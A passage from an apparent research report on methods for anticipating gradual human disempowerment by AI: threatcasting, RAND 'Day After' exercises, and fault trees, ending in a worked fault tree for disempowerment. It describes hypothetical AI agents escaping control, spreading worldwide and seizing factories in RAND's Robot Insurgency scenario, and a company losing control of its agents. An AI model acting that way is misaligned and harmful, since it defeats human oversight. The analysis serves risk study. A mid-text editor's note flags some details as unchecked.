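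The most informative indicator would appear last. By the time several unlawful decisions had stood for two years, the agency would depend on the system and might need years to train new staff. The drills could stop five years earlier, when it would be easy to bring them back. An official could therefore reasonably respond to the end of the drills, the weaker indicator, without being sure which future it belonged to.

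Artner and colleagues describe a more general problem: when indicators are applied to complex problems, they depend on historical precedents, which may not signal a break with the past. Intelligence agencies traditionally used indicators to warn of hostile action by a single decision-maker, who has to move troops or fuel before attacking. Gradual disempowerment has no commander whose preparations an analyst could watch, and no earlier case to show what the warning signs look like. Some of the indicators in the documents that Artner and colleagues read were also so general that they would probably be hard to detect or measure.

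A list of indicators should therefore include some that would count against the story, such as a drill in which staff pay 50,000 claims on time without the AI system. If the agency passes such a drill every year until 2036, this link fails, and the analyst has to drop the story or find another reason for the court to give way.

---

This editor's note is not part of the section. The supplied pages did not include the primer's What If? chapter, its worked example, the handbook's version or the text of Chang and colleagues. I replaced the primer's example with the India illustration.

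These parts come from my background knowledge and need checking against the originals:
- the primer and handbook steps
- the Chang critique
- the account of high-impact/low-probability analysis
- the details about India
- the point about American courts

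## Threatcasting and "Day After" exercises

Threatcasting and "Day After" exercises require a group, unlike a What If? analysis, which an analyst can do alone. Participants spend a few hours imagining themselves in an unwanted future, then return to the present to decide what someone should do about it. Both methods developed in American defense planning, and their organizers have since applied them to advanced AI. Both usually rely on a dramatic event, such as a bomb or a cyberattack, but the reference end state contains no such event.

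### Threatcasting

The futurist Brian David Johnson developed threatcasting in the 2010s to help mixed groups plan against threats about ten years away. He directs the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University, which works with the Army Cyber Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point. *A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2017) describes a workshop at West Point in August 2016, where 25 people from government, the military, universities and industry spent two days imagining cyber threats in 2026.

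Seven experts spoke first, on subjects ranging from autonomous vehicles to how the human mind detects threats. Seven teams picked out the main points of each talk, then rolled dice to select one point from each speaker. Each team had to fit its seven points into a story about "a person in a place doing a thing" whose life the threat disrupts. In one story, Mike supervises a distribution center in Brooklyn in 2025. Terrorists hijack millions of smart refrigerators and make them order milk. The AI that runs the supply chain assigns its trucks to the profitable milk orders and leaves spare parts for the port's radiation scanners in a Pennsylvania warehouse, so a container with a dirty bomb gets through uninspected.

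The dice help keep participants from repeating what they already believed, since few people would get from milk to a dirty bomb by extending a trend. But the organizers chose the speakers, whose talks supplied all the ingredients for the stories. Johnson holds that no single future is correct and looks for themes that recur across the workshop's fourteen stories. Because all the teams heard the same talks, a recurring theme may only reflect what the speakers emphasized. The fourteen stories are also a tiny share of those possible. If each talk had supplied six points, the dice could have produced $6^7 = 279{,}936$ combinations.

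The teams then work back from 2026 and separate gates from flags. Gates are things the Army can do, such as pressing for international standards on human control of automated systems. The Army can only watch for flags, such as irresistible economic pressure to take humans out of those systems. Like Robinson's steps, the exercise ends in dated tasks, with milestones four and eight years ahead. For example, participants wanted to have, by 2020, a way to measure how much human backup an automated system has and minimum levels of backup for critical systems.

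Whether something is a gate or a flag depends on who takes part in the exercise. The Army can't stop companies from replacing staff to save money, but a legislature can restrict the practice and a company can decline to do it. Anyone who reused the Army's list to study disempowerment would therefore be assuming weak regulation.

Johnson also suggests that if an expected flag doesn't appear, something may be wrong with the imagined future. This rule is useful, but he also lets participants respond by moving the future to a later date. If they can always do that, they never have to conclude that the imagined future was wrong.

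### An AI report, from talks to recommendations

*The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) reports on a second workshop, held in May 2017, about AI as a weapon. The 47 participants first heard six talks, including one by the writer Sam Harris on whether people can develop AI without losing control of it and one by Dave Gioe on human intelligence gathering in a digital world. They then wrote 22 futures set in 2027.

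One of the resulting stories is close to Gioe's subject. Harriet Downs programs AI trading systems at Goldman Sachs. A stranger on her train shows her a compromising video and demands that she insert code to make the systems sell millions of shares at once, so that his friends can profit from the crash. He seems to know everything about her family, habits and work.

After the workshop, Johnson and colleagues grouped the futures into three threats. Harriet's story illustrates "AI surveillance and coercion", in which an adversary finds people to blackmail by using AI to combine social media, medical records, camera footage and location data. The other two are hidden "factories" for AI weapons and the "careless destabilization" of the economy and society.

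Several of the recommendations would help Harriet. Companies should keep any one person from having too much authority over data, and should run whistleblower programs that make employees harder to blackmail. Governments should keep human-controlled backup systems for vetting employees. A bank could act on the first two within a year, and both would also work against a blackmailer without AI. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance and coercion are old threats, but argue that AI increases their speed and reach.

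Other recommendations are less closely tied to any story. Johnson and colleagues suggest that governments explore an international body to prevent the weaponization of AI, and they advise individuals to trust their gut, but a panel of experts could have proposed either without imagining 2027.

### The "Day After" format

In a "Day After" exercise, players must respond to a crisis before they consider its causes. The policy research organization RAND developed the format for the US Air Force. In *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), teams had to decide how to respond to scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, its allies or other countries.

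RAND later adapted the exercise to attacks on computer networks. Senior security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies played "The Day After... in Cyberspace" for the Pentagon between January and June 1995, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* explains that the players faced a political and military crisis set in 2000. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the purpose as helping to build a national consensus on strategy. This is a different aim from discovering what might cause such a crisis.

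In the full format, players respond to the crisis, respond again after it develops, and then go back to the time before it began. In this last phase, they use what they learned from responding to consider what someone could have done to prevent the crisis or make it easier to handle. For example, a player who asked for a list of hospitals with backup power, and learned that nobody has one, knows to request that list in the present.

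### RAND's exercises on advanced AI

RAND now runs "Day After" exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, one of the researchers involved, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since put the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI.

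*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report in the same series, describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 places across the four groups, current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and other research organizations filled 33.

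In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They didn't think the government could do both. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything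 else, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut down only those.

Every group discussed the attacker's identity, which is unsurprising because RAND withheld it in the first turn. The doubt about selective shutdowns is more informative because it concerns what the government could do in 2025, which an official could investigate without waiting for an attack.

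Only some runs of the AGI exercises return players to the time before the crisis. In two Robot Insurgency runs that included this step, players discussed building shutdown switches into networked products and raised concerns about security and civil rights. An attacker could also use a switch that lets a government turn off every delivery robot in a city.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of ten exercises with 119 participants. In its scenario, Viral Uplift, a virus that someone designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. Like Robot Insurgency, the scenario gives players an emergency that nobody could miss.

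### Whether either format has found real risks

There seems to be no published study comparing the results of either format with later events. But participants in the 2016 workshop imagined 2026, so their 24 flags can now be checked informally. Several have happened. The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in January 2017. American regulators repealed net neutrality rules that December, and there was a global recession in 2020. Another flag, the abolition of the European Union's privacy laws, looked less likely after stricter rules took effect in 2018.

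These successes are weak evidence for the method. A global recession is fairly likely in any ten-year period, and Donald Trump was already campaigning against the trade agreement when the workshop took place. Other flags came from that summer's news. One was a hack of Pokémon Go, a mobile game released the month before, and another cited the Dallas police's use of a robot to kill a gunman that July. The list may reflect what worried people in August 2016 more than what they learned by reasoning backward from 2026.

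The refrigerator story came closer to a real success. In October 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and video recorders to take major websites offline. But security researchers had been warning about household devices for years, and the Army didn't announce the workshop's report until February 2017, according to the Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017). The story also depicted driverless trucks as common by 2025, when they were still rare.

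"Day After" exercises are even harder to score. The crisis RAND imagined for 2000 didn't happen, but RAND had not offered it as a forecast. In the AGI exercises, RAND's researchers write the attack into the scenario, so a similar attack in real life would be evidence of their judgment, not of the exercise's ability to find risks. The players identify gaps in preparation, which may be real even if the attack never comes.

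A fairer test would give two groups the same talks and ask both for flags with probabilities, but have only one group write stories and work backward from them. If that group's flags were no more accurate than the other group's after ten years, the stories probably hadn't helped it foresee anything.

### An end state that has no crisis

Smith and colleagues rehearse crises because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through them. If they are right, gradual disempowerment is a difficult case for governments as well as for exercise designers, because it may never produce a crisis that would make officials act.

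Robot Insurgency is set only 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little. This lets officials use what they know about their jobs, but nobody can make the same assumption about 2050. Threatcasting fits better because a workshop held in 2026 would imagine 2036, four years before people in the reference end state have lost their influence. Its milestones would fall in 2030 and 2034.

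The need for a villain is a more serious problem. Johnson and colleagues found that many attackers in the 2017 stories worked slowly, but even a slow attacker has a plan that someone can uncover. In one of these stories, Dr. Lei, who works in rural Taiwan, overrules her medical AI for the first time in two years and wonders whether it has been wrong before without her noticing. This could be a story about a doctor who has gradually stopped using her own judgment, but it ends with her wondering who is behind the error, and participants who start from that question will look for a hacker.

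A story from the 2016 workshop suggests a way around this. Hospitals in San Francisco use robots to manage pain, and someone sabotages the robots so that they cause it. Regulators want to switch them off, but the hospitals no longer have enough trained staff or drugs to do without them. An exercise designer could keep the dependence but remove the sabotage, so that the robots work well. In this version, a new health minister wins office in 2041 by promising that any patient can choose a human nurse. The minister orders hospitals to provide one, but they can't, and the order lapses.

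Players would first try to rescue the order, then go back to 2028 and 2034 and decide whether to close a half-empty nursing college or accept a cheaper robot contract. Each choice should look reasonable, and the facilitator shouldn't say which one makes the minister's promise impossible to keep.

| What the format usually relies on | What a designer could use instead | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
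| An attack on a particular date | The day someone tries to reverse a decision and fails | Urgency, because nobody is hurt |
| An attacker | Several managers with ordinary reasons to automate | A culprit to find and stop |
| A flag, after which there is no going back | A measured level, such as the number of nurses who can work without robots | A clear moment to act |
| One team in one crisis | Successive holders of the same offices | A short session and familiar conditions |

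Less drama may be an advantage, since vividly imagining an event can make people think it more likely without new evidence. But officials may find the minister's failed order too dull to care about.

Players might also propose a way out that the designer hadn't considered. The minister could reopen the colleges and have nurses ready by 2045. If that works, people still have influence and the scenario falls short of the reference end state. A facilitator could announce that the colleges fail, much as the second turn of a "Day After" exercise usually makes the crisis worse, but that would assume the outcome instead of explaining it. It would be better to write down each escape the players propose and why it would fail. If the designer can't explain why, the players have found a counter-mechanism that the story left out.

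## Fault trees and the causes they leave out

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks one unwanted event into the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. Like a threatcasting story, it starts from a bad outcome and works back to causes. But while a story follows one route, someone drawing a fault tree has to list every route they know of, so the quality of the tree is limited by the quality of that list.

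### From missile silos to reactors

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the US Air Force, which wanted to know how likely its Minuteman nuclear missiles were to launch by accident. In a history of the method, Ericson (1999) credits H. A. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell with developing it and Dave Haasl of Boeing with recognizing its wider value. No Minuteman had ever launched by accident, so the Air Force could not estimate the risk from past accidents. But engineers had failure rates for electronic parts, and a fault tree let them combine those rates into a probability of accidental launch.

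Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* lists three purposes for the program: to determine the probabilities of accidental and faulty launches, to identify the failures that contribute too much to them, and to recommend corrections. Its sample tree divides an accidental launch into three branches. A fault could start the launch sequence from the beginning, random failures could carry out the launch steps without the sequence, or random failures could carry out some of the steps and the sequence could then start partway through.

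The plan also specifies what the trees leave out. Contractors were to assume that workers had connected the system properly and that crews were operating it properly, so the trees omit errors such as a technician crossing two wires. Contractors also assumed that any part that had to work normally for a fault to spread did so. This made the estimates more pessimistic, because it ignored the chance that a second breakdown would stop the first. A story told backward from human disempowerment makes a similar omission when it leaves out protest or regulation, but Boeing wrote its omission down, so a reader could object to it.

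Reactor engineers later began using fault trees. According to the University of Idaho's *Fault trees*, the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study essentially formalized them as part of risk assessment.

### How to calculate a fault tree

The unwanted event at the head of the tree is called the top event. The basic events at the bottom are those the analyst doesn't break down further, ideally because someone has measured how often they happen. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

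Suppose a hospital has two pumps to keep its basement dry, and the top event is that neither pump works during a storm. Four basic events could contribute: the main pump's motor fails ($A$), the backup pump's motor fails ($B$), the power supply to both pumps fails ($C$), or the float switch that starts both pumps sticks ($D$). Each pump stops if its own motor fails, if the power fails or if the switch sticks, and the top event requires both pumps to stop:

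$$\text{Top} = (A \text{ or } C \text{ or } D) \text{ and } (B \text{ or } C \text{ or } D) = C \text{ or } D \text{ or } (A \text{ and } B).$$

The simplified form on the right lists the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. Teaching slides from the University of Nottingham describe it as a "necessary and sufficient" list of failed components. Here the minimal cut sets are $\{C\}$, $\{D\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. A power failure together with a broken motor would also stop both pumps, but that combination is not minimal because the power failure is enough by itself.

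If the four events are independent and have probabilities of 2, 5, 1 and 0.4 percent, the probability of the top event is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)(1 - 0.004)(1 - 0.02 \times 0.05) \approx 0.0149,$$

or about 1.5 percent per storm.

| Basic event | Probability per storm | Probability of the top event if this basic event never happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main motor fails | 2% | 1.4% |
| Backup motor fails | 5% | 1.4% |
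| Power fails | 1% | 0.5% |
| Float switch sticks | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The backup motor is the part most likely to fail, but a perfect one would hardly help, because the power supply and the switch can each stop both pumps. An engineer who told a vivid story about the old backup motor might persuade the hospital to replace the wrong part. *Fault trees for decision making in systems analysis*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes IMPORTANCE, a 1970s program that ranked events this way in much larger trees.

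The tree also prevents a serious arithmetic mistake. The main pump has a 3.4 percent chance of stopping and the backup a 6.3 percent chance. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2 percent chance that both pumps stop, which is about seven times too low because the same power failure can stop both.

Two engineers can agree on the tree but disagree about the probabilities. If one of them thinks the float switch sticks in 4 percent of storms, the cut sets stay the same and the overall probability rises to about 5 percent. When a skeptic doubts a story, it is often unclear whether they doubt that the steps lead to the outcome or only that the steps will happen.

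Calculations for large systems usually rely on approximations. *Can We Trust PSA?* compares two ways of calculating the same probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) models, which are used in the nuclear industry. It concludes that the usual method, based on minimal cut sets, gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

But better arithmetic wouldn't help with a missing cause. Suppose both pumps empty into one pipe, and leaves block it in 2 percent of storms. The real risk is then about 3.5 percent, more than twice the calculated figure, but an engineer who forgot the pipe would find nothing wrong with the tree or the calculation.

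### The car that would not start

Baruch Fischhoff, who also described creeping determinism, worked with Slovic and Lichtenstein on *Fault Trees* (1978), which tested whether people notice when a tree leaves out important causes. The top event was a car that fails to start, a problem most adults know something about.

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism. Each contained more specific faults, and a seventh branch covered "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the named branches.

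Removing branches from a fault tree doesn't change why cars break down, so people who saw a pruned tree should have moved the whole share of the missing branches to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8 percent, the starting system 20 percent, ignition 14 percent and vandalism 5 percent. With those last three branches removed, "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent.

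| Participants | Branches removed | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", pruned tree | Where it should have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The students moved only about a sixth of the missing share in the first case and just over a quarter in the second. Most of the rest went to the branches still shown. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent when the first three branches disappeared. Asking students to consider what the tree might be missing helped only partly.

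The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and must all have known that cars have ignition systems. They did better than the students but still moved only about two-fifths of the missing share. Their mistake can't have come from ignorance of the causes. When the tree left a cause out, they seem either not to have thought of it or to have given it too little weight.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the form of the tree without removing any causes. Giving more detail, either throughout the tree or on some branches, had only small effects. When one branch was split into two, people judged its faults more important and gave them a larger combined share. An analyst can therefore change readers' estimates just by changing how the causes are grouped.

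The experiment measured whether people's answers were consistent. It didn't measure accuracy, because nobody compared either group's answers with repair records. The figures in the last column come from the group that saw the full tree, and those people may have given too much weight to the branches it named. But the two groups gave very different answers about the same cars, so they can't both have been right.

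### Why people overlook missing branches

The participants may have reasonably assumed that an expert's diagram of why cars don't start would include the main reasons, leaving little for "all other problems". If so, the experiment shows only that people trust researchers not to mislead them.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One, availability, is that people underestimate causes that don't come to mind. The other, ambiguity, is that people put a missing cause under a branch that remains. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, for example, someone might count a faulty switch as a battery problem. The researchers varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed which causes people came up with and how people sorted them.

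Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow couldn't trace any of the error to those expectations. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity in the categories adds to the problem when designers can't remove it. This matters for real fault trees because the people who draw them usually aren't trying to mislead anyone, and can't be expected to warn readers about causes they didn't think of.

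Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, proposed a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Each branch starts at about 14 percent when there are seven and 25 percent when there are four, so the battery's starting share rises whether or not it is related to the missing causes. Splitting the fuel system into two branches would raise its combined starting share from one-seventh to two-eighths. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the way possibilities were divided affected people's estimates, including those of continuous quantities, and that earlier explanations couldn't fully account for this. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

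If availability is the main problem, reminding people of a missing cause should improve their estimates. But if people start by dividing probability equally among the branches, adding almost any branch, even a trivial one, will change their estimates. Both mechanisms probably operate, so a longer tree isn't necessarily more accurate.

Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more gave more accurate and less biased answers than people who knew less, but they also failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. This agrees with the results for mechanics.

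*Support Theory* (1994) extends the point beyond fault trees. It proposes that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself, so breaking a hypothesis into parts makes it seem more likely, and breaking up the alternative makes it seem less likely. In one experiment, doctors read about a patient with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above". They gave "none of the above" about 50 percent on average. Another group saw three more named diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent.

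According to *Support Theory*, the effect is stronger when people judge the probability of one event than when they judge how often something happens. The car experiment asked for frequencies, so it may understate the problem for an event such as human disempowerment, which would happen at most once.

Detailed trees can therefore exaggerate a danger as easily as short ones can understate it. Suppose an analyst lists 100 independent ways for something to go wrong and gives each at least a 1 percent chance, however far-fetched it is. The chance that at least one happens is then at least $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. With ten items, that minimum is only about 10 percent.

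Comparing separately drawn trees gives a rough idea of how many causes are missing. If one team lists 20 causes, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's causes. If it also found half of all causes, there are about $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$ in total, of which the teams have named 25. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But the method assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams that had read the same books would miss many of the same causes, so 30 would probably be too low.

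### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry provided a much larger test of whether specialists could list the ways a system might fail. The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the risk from American nuclear power plants by examining two of them in detail. Its analysts used event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. They then used fault trees to estimate how likely each system was to fail. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

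Event trees worked forward from a particular fault to show which safety systems mattered, and fault trees worked backward to show what could disable those systems. The study found that small leaks, equipment upsets and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety debates. This was a discovery because engineers with much the same facts had been concentrating on the pipe breaks.

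A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown that an accident could have a cause outside the usual list. In March 1975, while the study was in progress, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to insulation, and the fire damaged cables that controlled several safety systems. The study's final report included an analysis of the fire.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis called the study's methods an important advance but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group couldn't say whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. It accepted that nobody could prove a set of trees complete, but thought analysts should be able to give reasonable assurance that the causes they had left out added little to the risk. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement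 of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, on March 28, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they thought the system contained too much water. About half of the core melted.

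None of the equipment failures was unusual, and the study had considered stuck relief valves. But its fault trees poorly represented the possibility that a crew would misread the situation and turn down a safety system that was working. Analysts at the time mostly treated human error as a failure to do something, such as open a valve, and could estimate how often that happened. It is much harder to list the wrong actions that might seem right to someone with misleading instruments.

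By then, American reactors had run for somewhat more than 400 reactor-years. If the study's estimate had been right for all of them, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would have been about 2 percent. That suggests the estimate was too low, at least for some plants, but one accident isn't enough to tell by how much. Three Mile Island's reactor also had a different design from the two in the study, and its relief valve was more likely to open after a loss of feedwater.

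The missing cause was in an operating record. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover the core at another plant, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

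Regulators used fault trees more after the accident. They could compare a tree with incidents such as the one at Davis-Besse, add the missing branch, and look for the same weakness at other plants, even if they still didn't trust the total probability.

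## A fault tree for human disempowerment

Every probability in the fault tree below is invented, because nobody can check a tree for human disempowerment against past incidents, as engineers can for a reactor. Drawing the tree is still useful because the analyst has to decide which losses must occur together to produce disempowerment, and which share a cause. Drawing it also soon shows where a diagram of separate failures stops fitting a slow loss of influence.

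### Stating the top event

A top event has to be defined so that an observer can tell whether it has happened. In the reference end state, many people have seriously tried to change decisions and failed, but the description includes no numbers. To use it as a top event, the analyst has to add a measure, a level and a duration.

- Measure: the share of serious, peaceful attempts to reverse a consequential decision by an AI-run institution that succeed within two years. Lawsuits that reach a final ruling count as attempts, as do a winning party's election promises and strikes by at least 50,000 people.
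- Level: no successes in at least 300 attempts.
- Duration: the ten years from the start of 2040 to the end of 2049.

The number of attempts matters because a few failures prove little. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would all fail about 82 percent of the time, but 300 would all fail only about 5 percent.

A threshold of zero is so strict that if one court reversed one benefits cut in 2044, the top event would not have occurred, although few people would conclude that the public had kept its influence. A threshold of 1 percent would allow for such exceptions, but someone would have to justify choosing 1 percent rather than 3. A success rate also does not show who succeeds, since 3 percent could mean that everyone wins occasionally or that only a few large companies ever do. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge the same gap in their measure of agency, which leaves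 open how influence is distributed and which decisions people can contest.

### The tree

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. The tree puts these three losses under an AND gate, together with the failure of every means of restoring influence. Sienicki and Sienicki also require lost influence and the lack of a realistic way to restore it, but they add that this lack must be permanent. The tree expands only the restoration branch.

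- Top event: no serious attempt succeeds from 2040 to 2049 (AND)
  - Economy: people can't change decisions by what they buy or by refusing to work
  - State: people can't change decisions by voting or suing
  - Culture: people's arguments no longer spread widely enough to put pressure on institutions
  - Restoration: every means of regaining influence fails (AND)
    - Staff can't take the work back (OR)
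      - Too few people understand the work without AI ($A$)
      - Nobody can read the records without the existing AI system ($B$)
    - Nobody can install a replacement system that obeys people (OR)
      - Too few people understand the work without AI ($A$), so nobody can check the replacement
      - No supplier offers one ($C$)
    - Parliament can't impose new rules (OR)
      - Too few people understand the work without AI ($A$), so nobody can draft workable rules
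      - A treaty or constitution forbids the rules ($D$)

As with the hospital pumps, a little algebra shows which combinations of basic events are enough:

$$\text{Restoration fails} = (A \text{ or } B) \text{ and } (A \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (A \text{ or } D) = A \text{ or } (B \text{ and } C \text{ and } D).$$

A shortage of people who understand the work would defeat all three means of restoration, even though they look separate. Suppose this shortage ($A$) has a 20 percent chance, each means has a 50 percent chance of failing for some other reason, and these four events are independent. Restoration then fails with probability $1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.5^3) = 0.30$. Preventing $A$, the least likely of the four, lowers this to 12.5 percent, while preventing any one of the others lowers it only to 20 percent.

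This result depends on the analyst having written $A$ in three places. Another analyst might think that outside experts could check a replacement system and draft new rules, and so write $A$ only under the first means. With the same probabilities, restoration would then fail 15 percent of the time, and preventing $A$ would lower that only to 12.5 percent. The two analysts would give different advice because they disagree about how quickly outsiders can learn an agency's work. A government could investigate that by timing a team of outsiders as they check a sample of the agency's decisions.

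Omitting a means of restoration from this branch makes disempowerment look more likely than it is, because the AND gate requires every means to fail. This is the opposite of what happens when a cause is left out of a reactor's tree. If a country could also borrow trained officials from a neighbor, and this failed half the time independently of the other means, the chance that restoration fails would drop from 30 percent to 15. An analyst who has assumed the end state has little reason to look for such options.

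### How a shared cause changes the total

Suppose each of the four conditions under the top event has a 30 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four occur is $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, or less than 1 percent.

This calculation treats every condition as necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against multiplying risk factors, because a zero for any factor then makes the total zero, which they say needs a specific justification. The cultural condition is the doubtful one, because people might argue freely and organize huge campaigns while courts and ministries remained unable to act on them. If the end state can occur without cultural loss, only three conditions are needed and the chance rises to 2.7 percent.

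Independence is a much bigger problem. By 2032, AI might do nearly all office work more cheaply and reliably than people. This could weaken workers' bargaining power, lead ministries to stop training staff, and fill the media with machine-written material. Suppose such a shared cause has a 25 percent chance of occurring. If it occurs, each of the four conditions has a 90 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Given the presence or absence of the shared cause, the conditions are independent. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall:

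$$0.25(0.9) + 0.75(0.1) = 0.3.$$

But the chance that all four occur is now

$$0.25(0.9^4) + 0.75(0.1^4) \approx 0.164,$$

about twenty times the earlier figure. A reviewer who checked the four estimates one at a time would find no difference between the two calculations. Four conditions with a 30 percent chance each can have any joint probability from zero, if all four never coincide, to 30 percent, if they always do.

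With the shared cause, the chance that restoration also fails is about 90 percent once people have lost their influence over the economy, the state and culture. If the conditions were independent, it would be 30 percent. If policymakers could prevent the shared cause, the chance that all four conditions hold would fall to 1 in 10,000. Making any one condition somewhat less likely would reduce that chance far less.

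Analysts can represent a shared cause with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits these networks with making causal structure explicit and letting analysts update estimates as evidence arrives. But the calculations become hard in large networks, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities. If four on/off conditions might depend on one another in any way, analysts need 15 separate probabilities, and for ten conditions they need 1,023. The example above needed only three because it treated all four conditions alike.

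### What an on/off diagram leaves out

People can lose influence by degrees, unlike a pump, which either runs or doesn't. Suppose reversing a decision requires a reviewer to notice an error, a court to agree, the agency to comply, and the change to survive the next budget. If each step still works a quarter of the time, none has failed outright, but only one attempt in 256 succeeds. There is about a 31 percent chance that 300 attempts would all fail.

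The failure may also have no specific date. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered using fault trees to study how an AI company could lose control of its own AI agents. They decided against it partly because fault trees assume a clearly identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

Feedback is harder still to fit into a tree, because an event can't appear beneath itself. Let $g$ be the share of a ministry's work that its staff can no longer do without AI. Suppose this share grows by a tenth each year, because people lose skills they don't practice, while training wins back two percentage points:

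$$g_{t+1} = 1.1\,g_t - 0.02.$$

The two effects cancel out at 20 percent, the threshold above which the usual training no longer keeps up. A ministry that starts at 10 percent recovers fully in about eight years, but one that starts at 30 percent in 2026 reaches 58 percent by 2040. In the tree, all of this has to fit into one yes-or-no event, "too few people understand the work without AI".

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that responses can dampen a disruption as well as worsen it, and that analysts have to establish the direction and strength of the feedback for each system. In the example, doubling the training moves the threshold to 40 percent, and the ministry that started at 30 percent recovers.

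An analyst could unroll a loop by drawing a separate copy of each condition for every year. Four conditions over fourteen years make 56 events. If each event depends on all four conditions in the year before, the diagram needs more than 800 probabilities, and nobody has data for even a small part of them. The analyst could reduce that number by assuming that the same probabilities apply every year.

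The tree also has to account for repair, because the top event must last. Suppose people have lost their influence over the economy, the state and culture by 2040, and each year they have an independent 10 percent chance of regaining it in each area. The chance that they regain no influence in any area within ten years is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 percent. An ordinary tree that records only whether each loss happened would leave out the possibility of recovery. Repairs could also share a cause, such as a reforming government, or become less likely as people forget how to run things themselves.

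Finally, people and AI systems can change their behavior in response to a fault tree, unlike a float switch. A parliament that reads one might fund more training, for example. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare modeling modern AI to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They warn that AI systems can create ways of failing that nobody put in the diagram.

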